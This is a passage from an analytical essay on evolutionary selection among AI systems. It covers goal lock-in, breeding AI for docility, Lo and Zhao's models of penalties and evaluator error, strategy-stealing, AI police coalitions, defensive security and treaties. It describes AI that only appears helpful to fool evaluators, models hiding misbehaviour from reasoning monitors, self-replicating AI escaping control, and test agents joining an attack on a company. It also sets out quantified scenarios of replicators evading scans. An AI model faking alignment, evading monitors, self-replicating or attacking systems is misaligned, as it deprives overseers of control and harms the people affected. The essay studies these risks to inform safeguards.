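Locking an AI system's goals preserves errors as well as good behaviour. Suppose a developer gives an assistant the goal of satisfying customers, as measured by their ratings, then locks the goal and releases a million copies. A year later, the developer discovers that the assistants flatter people and hide bad news. Normally the developer would retrain the model. But if the lock also applies to successors, every later version has the same goal, and a system that protects its goal may resist correction as if it were tampering.

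Identical copies make such an error harder to notice and to survive. In a varied population, some assistants would have given customers bad news, and people could have compared the results. Identical copies also all fail in the same circumstances, as when the lineage of fast workers dies out in the first month that favours careful work. In Lo and Zhao's model of a wrong evaluation target, natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly, but a complete ban on variation would also remove that correction.

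A developer could instead keep a key that lets authorised people, but not the AI system, change the goal. They could then fix mistakes, but anyone who stole the key or forced its holders to use it could redirect a million assistants at once. Without a key, the developer has to choose the right goal and train it into the system correctly at the first attempt, with no reliable way to verify the result. If such assistants came to run most of a society's institutions, a mistake in their goal could become permanent, which is known as value lock-in.

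## Selecting AI systems for human-friendly traits

A developer who can't keep AI systems from changing can still choose which ones to copy. The hasty office assistant spreads because speed is rewarded more than caution. If the people who authorise copies approved more of the cautious variant, selection would spread caution instead. This approach uses selection rather than trying to stop it, so its success depends on who does the selecting and how well they can tell variants apart.

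### The case from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give the fullest argument that this can work. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient, which is the opposite of selfish. These dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions as fully as wolves do. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control "go feral", and AI systems would do the same if they copied themselves without supervision.

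Boudry and Friederich use the distinction between breeding and natural selection to argue against Hendrycks. He starts from Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also satisfies, but he bases his conclusion that selection produces selfish creatures on cases where nobody chooses which ones reproduce. So far, people have done the choosing for AI; GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

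Boudry and Friederich also do not think that competition between companies must undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas AI can go wrong in many unrelated ways, and engineers understand neural networks far less well than aeroplanes. Customers also notice a plane crash, but may never find out that their AI assistant skips its safety checks.

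An AI system that understood how people were selecting might hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They add that, in a Darwinian explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that AI systems may be harder to control through breeding than animals were. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the animal. Developers breed AI systems for intelligence, and people control other species mainly because people are more intelligent. Each successful round of breeding would therefore reduce the advantage that lets people stay in control.

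Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are good evidence that a system can be skilled without wanting to escape, but because they can't write code or persuade anyone, they are poor evidence about whether people could contain a system that did try.

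The two sides also disagree about open models, which anyone can modify. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that because so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a downstream platform may then select for engagement or for getting past filters.

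Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, often unthinking ones. He expects a variety of breeders to make a single selfish type of AI less likely, because they would select for different traits. If a platform breeds its AI to be addictive, he blames the people who wanted that, as one would with addictive cigarettes.

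Selection by many breeders can still favor a single trait if they share a preference for it. Suppose thousands of people modify a model to their own taste, and their preferences about tone and subject cancel out, but nearly everyone likes flattery a little, so variants that flatter their users leave 5% more copies per round. Flattering variants then rise from 1% of the population to 57% in 100 rounds, although nobody set out to breed a flatterer. Boudry could fairly call this domestication, since humans made every choice, but the remedy has still failed, even though no AI system went feral.

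Boudry sent *PNAS* a shortened version of his case, and Müller and colleagues answered it in July 2026. They worry that testers see only how a complex system behaves, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and they think this problem remains even when humans control all the breeding. The trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control makes the problem worse.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia, knowing nothing about genes. Such ignorance sometimes caused trouble, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. But a breeder can throw out a poisonous potato and try again. Selecting by behaviour works when mistakes are small enough to learn from, and there might be no second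 attempt if an AI system had already copied itself onto thousands of machines.

The two sides don't address each other's arguments about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI gains leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or emerged in training, and could use that leverage to start replicating. Boudry says that language models only reproduce the deceptive behaviour in the human writing they learned from. He adds that they gain nothing by it and that developers retrain models that show it. Even if he is right about why models deceive, a model's deception could still lead someone to run a copy of it.

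Müller and colleagues' most general argument rests on the precautionary principle. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want policy to plan for that outcome. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He argues that fear of nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, which he estimates caused tens of thousands of early deaths. He also notes that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. He has more sympathy for a narrower principle from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which covers only catastrophic and irreversible risks.

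Like Müller and colleagues, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so they disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. They differ mostly on how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other computers. They also compare AI to the virus behind Covid. Boudry answers that AI has always been under human control, while the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years. He also says that nobody can predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble, but this seems to support his opponents' case more than his own.

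### Four responses to a penalty

Neither side calculated how well breeding works when the breeder makes mistakes, but Lo and Zhao (2026) do so with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In the model, people evaluate AI systems and restrict the copying of any they judge to be self-directed, meaning that the system spends all its resources on replicating itself. The penalty, π, is the fraction of its copies that such a system loses. Evaluators misjudge a fraction ε of systems.

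Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI, each of which passes its behaviour on to its copies. Without a penalty, a self-directed system would leave *m* copies per generation.

| Type | Behaviour | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Spends everything on replication | *m*[1 − (1 − ε)π] |
| Compliant | Really helps people, at an alignment cost *c* | *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Stays self-directed, but pays *d* to look helpful | *m*(1 − *d*) |
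| Escape | Pays *e* to replicate where people have no control | *m*(1 − *e*) |

Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones only if the penalty is above

*c* / (1 − 2ε + *c*ε).

Below that level, being caught costs less than helping. Compliant systems outgrow the display and escape types only if the penalty is below

(*k* − *c*) / (ε(1 − *c*)),

where *k* is the smaller of *d* and *e*.

In Lo and Zhao's example, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, looking helpful reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Compliant systems then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. The growth factors below are fractions of *m*.

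| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

Harsh penalties fail because evaluators make mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 0.9, meaning that a penalised system loses 90% of its copies. A compliant lineage gives up 10% of its growth to help people, and evaluators wrongly penalise one in ten of its members, which removes another 9% of what remains. Its total loss is about 18%. A display lineage, which fools the evaluators, gives up 15% and is never penalised. A harsher penalty therefore hurts honest systems that evaluators misjudge without affecting dishonest ones that fool them.

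More accurate evaluation helps much more than harsher penalties. If evaluators were wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%, the penalty would no longer have an upper limit, because even a total ban on copying systems judged self-directed would leave compliance slightly ahead, at 0.855 against 0.850. But if the error rate stayed at 10% and looking helpful reduced a system's copying rate by 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would put compliance ahead. In this model, Harris's advice to use objective selection criteria means lowering the error rate, ε, and raising the reduction from looking helpful, *d*.

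The upper limit also depends on the assumption that evaluators never catch display systems. If they caught them one time in ten, as often as they wrongly penalise compliant ones, compliance would win in the example at any penalty above the lower limit. The result is therefore a reason for concern about tests that a system can learn to pass every time, rather than about harsh penalties in general.

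Display spreads in the model because evaluators let it multiply, without any system planning to deceive anyone, so the model avoids the circularity that Boudry and Friederich criticised. Lo and Zhao point to a similar effect in training. When Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, the models learned under strong pressure to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

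At a penalty of 0.9, display would need 124 generations to grow from 1% of a mostly compliant population to half. Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year, so this would take at least 31 years. The developers Boudry describes would have time to notice, if they had a test that display couldn't pass. Agents that edit their own instructions could have much shorter generations.

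### What happens when control ends

Lo and Zhao next suppose that people stop controlling which AI systems get copied. If selection has favored systems that only appear helpful when tested, the population looks helpful until then, and afterward openly behaves as it always would have without the tests. If selection has favored systems that really are helpful, the population is helpful when control ends, but the remaining incentives now determine which systems get copied.

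In the model, control affects the starting population but not the final one, as long as the fastest-growing type is present at all. If people support helpful and self-directed systems equally once control ends, helping brings no extra support but still reduces growth. If it reduces growth by 5% per AI generation, and one human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value in that time.

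If people continue to favour helpful systems, helpful behaviour may decline too slowly for them to notice. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. AI systems still chose the helpful action at least 87% of the time, on average, over the first human generation after control ended. The share of helpful actions then fell towards long-run levels of 48%, 38% and 20%, and a typical run took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to them. People in the first generation would have had good reason to think that their controls had worked permanently.

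### Helping people as insurance

The share of AI systems that help people can stay above zero in these cases because AI systems sometimes need people to repair them. Copies of one lineage share weights and data centres, so a single failure can affect all of them. If people mostly repair the copies that have been helping them, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

Suppose such a failure happens in a fraction *p* of AI generations. After it, people restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *a* be the lineage's ability to repair itself, relative to what people can do for it. If people provide only repairs, and *s* is above a half, the fastest-growing lineage takes the helpful action a fraction

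*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

of the time, or never if the formula gives a negative number and always if it gives more than 1. The first term is what the insurance is worth. The second grows when people repair the wrong copies, or when a lineage can repair itself, because both provide protection without the cost of helping.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a failure occurs in one generation out of 20 and helping reduces reproduction by 10%. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the fastest-growing lineage helps half the time and grows by about 78% a generation. A lineage that always helps grows by 75%, and one that never helps dies out at the first failure. Imperfect targeting and self-repair reduce how often the fastest-growing lineage helps, as follows.

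| Chance that people repair a helpful copy (*s*) | Helpful share with no self-repair | Helpful share if self-repair is a fifth as strong as human repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

An AI lineage can reduce its dependence on people by putting resources into its own repair systems. In the model, once this protects the lineage better than using the same resources to help people, it stops helping entirely. The AI population can also outgrow what people can repair. If human repair capacity is fixed, ten times as many copies get a tenth as much help each, so helping becomes less worthwhile even if no AI system gets better at repairing itself. Helping then disappears permanently if self-directed lineages can keep growing without human support.

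Some helpfulness may survive but be too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful actions raise the population's growth, self-directed ones lower it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, the human population shrinks unless at least half of all actions are eventually helpful. With 90% targeting and no self-repair, the helpful share in the table is only 38%.

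Complete dependence on human repair has a different benefit. If the human population shrinks, people repair fewer AI systems, so failures reduce the AI population and people can recover. If AI systems can repair themselves, their population may instead keep growing while the human population declines. In one set of 1,000 simulations with strong self-repair, AI systems became as helpful as people needed them to be within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The runs differed only in the random timing of failures.

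People can strengthen selection for helpfulness by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, for example with hardware or money. Suppose a reward is worth a fraction *B* of a system's normal growth and is targeted as accurately as repairs. Selection favours systems that always help if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, where *s* is the targeting accuracy and *c* is the fraction of growth lost by helping. If helping reduces growth by 10%, the reward must be at least 10% with perfect targeting, 12.5% at 90% accuracy and 50% at 60% accuracy. Rewards work even when no system fails, so they are a better basis for policy than waiting for AI systems to need rescue.

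These effects are theoretical, and nobody has observed them in a real AI population. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values. With repairs only and no self-repair, selection favoured enough helpfulness for people in 2.4% of them. A 20% reward raised that share to 36.4%. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody has recorded how often whole lineages of AI systems fail together.

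The insurance works best when copies of a lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't. This assumption is especially doubtful, because copies with the same weights and instructions may well all act alike. If they do, Lo and Zhao show that selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example with perfect targeting, helping disappears once self-repair reaches 53% of human capacity if copies act independently, but at only 16% if they all act alike.

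### Who pays for the checking

Someone has to make the effort to find out which AI systems are helpful. Lo and Zhao treat this effort as a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. In their model, some people check whether an AI system is helpful before they help it, and others help at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who check leave fewer descendants because of the extra effort and eventually disappear, and AI systems stop being helpful. If checking brings an extra benefit to those who do it, it can survive, but usually only if enough people already check to make AI systems more helpful.

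The model's least realistic assumption is that people inherit the tendency to check. A government could tax everyone and hire inspectors within a year, as governments already do for food, and Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance, because a company that pays for careful evaluation raises its own costs while its competitors also benefit from the safer market.

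People can penalise AI only if they can manage without it. Suppose keeping that ability reduces people's growth by 30%, and AI fails them in 6% of human generations. Lo and Zhao's formula then implies that only 6/30, or 20%, of people keep the ability. If a fully independent society could impose a penalty of 0.5, this society could impose only 0.1, which is less than the 0.12 needed for compliance in the earlier example. As AI becomes more reliable, people have less reason to stay independent of it, and their control over it weakens.

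### Tying human and AI descendants together

In Rainey's proposal, parents would hand down their AI to their children, which could give the AI a stake in people's success without any inspectors. The person and the AI would already affect each other's prospects and adapt to each other, and their descendants would inherit the partnership. Selection could then act on the pair, so an AI that damaged its owner's chances of having children would leave fewer copies of itself.

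*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes work by Rainey and Michael Hochberg on humans and AI becoming a single "evolutionary individual". It compares this idea, which it calls speculative, to the fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells.

Rainey's arrangement would align the interests of AI with those of people only if the AI spread mainly by inheritance, passing from parents to children. A person with two children leaves two copies of the AI in about 25 years. A variant that also copied itself onto one stranger's device each year would leave 25 more in that time, so it could spread even if it neglected its owner's family. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers already share improvements freely across lineages, which makes strict inheritance hard to maintain. The arrangement would therefore need a limit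 on other copying. Even with that limit, the AI could change many times between human generations.

It also doesn't select for quite the right trait, because an AI that pushed its owner to have five children would spread faster than one that helped its owner live well with one child.

### Who decides what counts as friendly

Breeding produces the traits that breeders want, and some have bred dogs to be vicious. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction.

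Even well-meaning people judge friendliness by different standards. A customer may call an assistant friendly because it agrees with him, while a regulator wants one that refuses dangerous requests. Lo and Zhao count an action as aligned if it benefits people but reduces the AI's own replication. They measure the benefit by human population growth, so an AI that provided good contraception might count as harmful.

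If millions of buyers decide which AI systems spread, no single group's idea of friendliness wins, but any taste the buyers share, such as a liking for flattery, drives selection whether or not it is good for them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over AI reproduction. A central authority could select against flattery, but it could just as easily select for loyalty to itself, and its mistakes would affect every lineage.

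An elected body could instead set a minimum standard and let buyers choose among the systems that meet it. This would keep some variety and leave decisions about the most dangerous traits to the elected body. But buyers' shared tastes would still drive selection among the approved systems, and if the approval test were easy to fool, systems that only appeared to meet the standard would spread.

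## Aligned AI systems as police and competitors

Breeding for friendly traits works only on AI systems whose copying people control. It can't affect an unconstrained replicator, an AI system that copies itself without following the limits that other systems follow. Some writers hope that aligned AI systems could deal with such replicators on people's behalf. They claim that aligned systems can grow just as fast, so that unconstrained replicators remain a small minority, and that aligned systems can find and stop the replicators. These claims are independent, since aligned systems might outgrow a rival they can't find, and a small number of them might catch rivals that would otherwise outgrow them.

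### Copying the rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) examined the hope of keeping pace with unaligned AI. The assumption is that a group of people with similar resources could match whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

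The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who placed it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy.

Suppose unconstrained replicators hold 1% of the world's computing power and people with aligned AI hold the rest. Those people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much computing power as the replicators. If every group can grow by the methods the replicators use, the groups will keep pace with them, and the replicators will still hold 1%.

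Aligned systems can postpone much of the work they do for people, so this work need not make them lose to competitors. The poster agent that gave half its surplus to charity fell far behind its rival. If it had invested the whole surplus and held the proceeds in trust for people, it would have kept up. Christiano envisions this kind of service, in which the user asks the AI to make money and to make sure that the user stays in control of it.

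However, people need food, clean air and protection throughout the contest, so an aligned system can't put off providing these until it ends. A replicator needs none of them and could even threaten to destroy them. An aligned system couldn't make the same threat without endangering the people it serves. The assumption also fails if nobody knows how to build an aligned system as capable as an unaligned one.

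In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that lets its user correct it has to respect the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than one that pursues the user's real interests with all its skill. People may also be unable to copy a strategy because it is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the AI should follow what its user would want on reflection, which includes gathering resources whose value the user can't judge. Wei Dai suspected him of assuming narrow instructions (schedule this appointment) when he argued that the AI would be safe and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow instructions applied to a step in training, not to the finished system. Even so, a broad mandate makes an AI both more competitive and harder for its user to check.

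Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about impatience. People who care little about the distant future will spend resources that a replicator would invest. Christiano expected this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, but Wei Dai thought even one such loss could greatly reduce the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

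### How fast a small disadvantage adds up

If strategy-stealing is imperfect, aligned systems are at a competitive disadvantage, and even a small one matters over enough generations. A rival that starts with 1% of the population and grows 10% faster per generation than everyone else makes up half the population after about 48 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.1).

| Rival's growth advantage per generation | Generations to parity from a 1% share | From a share of one in a million |
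|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 1,388 |
| 5% | 94 | 283 |
| 10% | 48 | 145 |
| 50% | 11 | 34 |

A head start therefore delays a rival less than one might expect. Making the rival 10,000 times rarer at the outset only triples the time to parity. If a generation lasts a year, 48 generations take 48 years, but if it lasts three days, they take less than five months.

A head start matters far more if the contest ends early. After 20 generations, the rival that grows 10% faster has risen from 1% to only about 6%. If aligned systems and their owners hold nearly all the chips and power stations by then, and can keep them, the rival has little room to grow. A lead can also widen by itself if larger populations grow faster, for example because they do more research. If one side starts four times as large as the other and grows by 20% a generation while the other grows by 10%, it will be more than nine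 times as large after ten generations.

Other advantages act on growth itself. Consider a simple case in which each copy lasts one generation and spends everything it earns on the computing power for its successors. Three things would then cancel a growth advantage of 10%:

- Suppliers of chips and energy charge the rival 10% more, or it pays that much extra to middlemen because it can't trade legally.
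- People give aligned systems 10% more to spend, in money, hardware or repairs.
- Somebody removes one in eleven of the rival's copies each generation.

None of these interventions is large, so aligned systems don't have to outcompete their rivals without help. But a subsidy has to rise if the rival finds a way to grow faster, and prices don't affect a replicator that steals its computers. Aligned systems need to either remove that replicator's copies or stop it from taking machines.

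### A coalition against defectors

Hendrycks proposes that AI systems, with human help, form an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. Many agents with different goals would give up some power to a common body in return for protection and order. If one agent tried to seize control or prey on the others, the rest would unite against it. Hendrycks takes the mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups banded together against would-be tyrants, and that weapons helped because they let a weak person defeat a strong one.

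The coalition works only while no agent is stronger than all the others together. Suppose it has 20 equal members and one starts to grow 10% faster than the rest. That member holds half of the total strength after 31 generations. If only 60% of the others' strength would join the fight, the fast grower matches it with 37.5% of the total, which it reaches after about 26 generations. Members therefore have to act while the fast grower still looks manageable, and each would prefer to leave the fighting to the others.

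The police also need a way to destroy or disable an AI system that won't stop. Hendrycks admits this may be difficult if AI systems have few weaknesses. He wants developers to build the technical means for open cooperation among AI systems early, because the internet's designers left security until later and people have been patching it ever since.

### Making targets harder to attack

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts less weight on catching offenders. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that harm them, and favouring protections that don't hand more power to a central authority. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) describes this as arming the potential victims, or "armor the sheep", as opposed to "hunt down all the wolves".

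Defending against a replicator mostly means having computers that it can't break into. The cloud machines in Anthropic's household study required no login, and a replicator would spread much less easily among devices that required one. Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over while doing catastrophic harm, so that everyone with a vulnerable machine has a reason to secure it.

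Buterin expects security to favour defenders eventually. If only an attacker has a superb bug-finding AI, the attacker will find many bugs, but if software developers have one too, they can find the same bugs before releasing the program. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the usual view among cybersecurity experts.

The effects of partial defences can also multiply. Buterin imagines reducing the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4 with cleaner air, 3 with immediate warnings to infected people and 1.5 with stronger immunity, for a combined factor of 18. If three layers of computer security had the same effects on a replicator with an R of 10, meaning that each copy makes ten more, they would reduce R to about 0.56 and its line would die out. But a variant that got past the strongest layer would have an R of 2.2, so the defences need to be strong enough to keep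 R below 1 even if any one layer fails.

Defenders wouldn't need the world's best AI, only one not far behind. Buterin developed this argument in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a single AI takes over the world and kills nearly everyone. If the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could equip buildings with sensors and air filters. He names three conditions for such a defence:

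- Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- It can't dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

The conditions are demanding. A power grid that no AI can hack doesn't stop an army of robots, so a country would also need forces strong enough to resist or deter one. Buterin concedes that many of his measures may be unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, but he thinks the rapid progress *AI 2027* assumes would help defenders too. He wants several parties to have advanced AI so that none gets far ahead. Wide access to capable models gives defenders better tools but also gives more people the means to start a replicator.

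Hendrycks's police force would work best if it could break into an offender's computers, while Buterin's defences would work best if nobody could break into anything. Very strong defences would stop a replicator from taking new machines, but the police couldn't easily remove it from those it already had. They would have to cut its electricity or network connection from outside. However, competition would be much weaker if nobody could take resources from anybody else. Such a defensive advantage is one of three ways to end competition, along with binding agreements and a single world authority.

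### Antibiotics and computer viruses

Policing favours the replicators that hide best, as a poorly enforced limit on copying does. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, argue that imperfect containment therefore undermines itself, as antibiotics do when they promote resistance. When police catch careless replicators, careful ones can also take over the computers those replicators were using.

Bacteria also get resistance from unrelated bacteria by taking up copies of their genes. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could similarly work out what it lacks in order to survive, then find code that provides it. A trick for hiding could therefore spread between unrelated lineages, and faster than any lineage that already has it spreads.

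AI police could combine methods, as doctors combine drugs to slow resistance. Suppose there are 10,000 rogue copies and one in 1,000 can evade a scan of network traffic, so about ten survive it. If one in 1,000 can also evade a check on payments, and the two abilities are independent, there is a 1% chance that any copy can evade both. Using the methods one after the other is much worse, because the ten survivors of the scan can multiply to 10,000 before the payment check begins. Borrowed code weakens even the combined approach, since a copy that can evade one method may acquire code for evading the other.

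Evasion also usually slows a copy's spread, for example when the copy hides by using little electricity and making few attacks. If its R falls below 1, its descendants will eventually die out even if the police never find them. Selection for evasion is most dangerous when hiding barely slows the spread.

Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will escape human control one day, and expects that they would then be very hard to get rid of completely. But he expects an arms race without a final winner. Hackers have written computer viruses for decades, including some that change their own code to avoid detection, and defenders have always adapted long before every computer was infected. He thinks that docile, well-aligned AI systems could defend against escaped ones in the same way. In his view, the arms race would become an existential threat only if a rogue AI with a slight edge improved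 itself so fast that nobody had time to respond.

The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders can live with a threat they never eliminate, but it's weaker evidence about replicators that improve themselves. A virus that scrambles its code looks different to a scanner but attacks in much the same way, and a human programmer usually has to give it a new method of attack. An AI replicator could look for new methods on every machine it reached and pass on those that worked.

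How quickly defenders respond matters a great deal. Suppose a variant that evades detection starts with 100 copies and doubles every three days. Defenders face about 1,000 copies if they find a countermeasure in ten days, about 100,000 if they take 30 days, and about 100 million if they take 60, provided there are that many machines to infect. Aligned AI could shorten the response, as long as people let it install the countermeasure without weeks of testing.

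Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. But a parasite usually depends on its hosts, so it suffers as they become rare. A replicator that could run power stations by itself would have no such reason to spare people. Boudry mentions the best-known exception, the large animals that early humans helped to wipe out. He replies that those animals were dumb, whereas escaped AI would have to compete with benign AI. His reply depends on people having capable aligned systems before they need them.

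### Guardians that fail together

A thousand guardians may be no better than one if they all make the same mistakes. Three guardians that each miss one replicator in ten would all miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent. But a thousand copies of the same model, given the same instructions and information, may all miss the same one in ten. Models from three companies would make more varied mistakes, though probably not fully independent ones, because developers train on much of the same text. If one replicator in 50 used a trick that no developer had thought of, all three companies' guardians would miss at least that 2%.

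Copies may also share a willingness to break the rules. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents with the message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the 700 ran on one internal model, though none of them were assigned to police the others. If guardians judge a situation the same way, adding more of them doesn't make it more likely that one will raise the alarm.

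Hendrycks says cooperation among AI systems would be catastrophic if they colluded against people. He hopes that a group of AI systems with differing goals would be less risky than a single powerful AI, and he wants people to stay part of that group. He compares this arrangement to the one between coral and the algae inside it, which give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make in return for shelter. But people may have little to offer advanced AI. Developers could design AI guardians that depend on human wellbeing, though Hendrycks expects that AI systems would eventually evolve to escape this dependence.

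Guardians are also subject to selection. If customers choose them by price, cheaper guardians that search less thoroughly will spread, since few customers can tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough. Guardians paid for each replicator they capture would earn more if they left a few alive to reproduce. Hendrycks retells a similar anecdote from colonial Delhi, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the money. Guardians would have a better incentive if they lost money whenever a replicator did damage, provided that an outsider measured the damage.

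### When the police become the strongest power

The advantages that would help aligned systems win would also make them hard to remove. A police force with a head start, most of the chips, a secure energy supply and public support could defeat a replicator, and probably its own government too. Hendrycks warns that power tends to concentrate in a few hands, and the coalition could not restrain the police if they were stronger than all its other members.

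They could reach that position without intending to. Suppose a force starts with 10% of the world's computing power, and in each generation it seizes and keeps 2% of everyone else's. It would hold half of the total after about 29 generations, even if every seizure were lawful. Returning seized machines to their owners, or auctioning them to many buyers, would prevent this kind of growth. The force might still ask for more computers each time the replicators improved, often with good reason.

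Buterin warns that where attacking is easier than defending, somebody can present themselves as the protector and stay in power permanently. A powerful AI could also subvert the police's central defence system and use it to attack. He especially distrusts arrangements that rely on a single well-meaning AI, since nobody could resist it if its goals turned out to be wrong. He also expects such an AI to become closely tied to the military, which would make it harder to keep aligned.

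One safeguard is to give the police powers that they can't use selectively. If liability and other rules weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. In one version, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a permit every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running. But this also means the system couldn't stop one replicator without stopping nearly everybody else. Routine policing requires the power to target individual offenders, and a police force that wanted to rule could use that power against its critics.

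## Agreements among states and companies

Competitors that do without safety checks, spending limits and guardians grow faster than those that use them. An agreement could remove that advantage if every competitor accepted the same limits at the same time, because none would then fall behind the others by being careful.

### Why competitors drop their limits

Suppose two companies or two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep a limit on their AI systems. In this made-up example, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

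| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A drops the limit | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each side gains 2 by dropping the limit, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein see between people and AI systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to AI companies, whose leading researchers increasingly think progress may have to slow, though no company can risk slowing down alone.

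The problem is easier if dropping the limit is dangerous for whoever drops it. If A got only 7 by dropping the limit while B kept it, because A's own agents might escape, A would keep the limit as long as it expected B to do the same. Each side would then need reassurance that the other will keep the limit more than it would need the threat of punishment. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much enforcement an agreement needs.

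When many states are involved, a single defector can be enough to destroy an agreement. Imagine 20 states with equal numbers of AI systems, of which 19 sign. The twentieth state's lineages grow 10% faster per year than the members' lineages, so its systems would make up half of the total after 31 years if every member stayed. But suppose one member leaves once outsiders have 10% of all systems, another leaves at 15%, and so on in steps of five percentage points, and each leaver's lineages then grow at the faster rate. The first member leaves in year eight, four more leave in year nine, and another four leave in year ten, when the outsiders' share passes half.

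Most of the damage comes from the members' reactions, so preventing it takes little effort if they act early. If the members had imposed trade penalties that cancelled the first outsider's advantage, its share would have stayed at 5% and no member would have left.

### Assadi's three conditions

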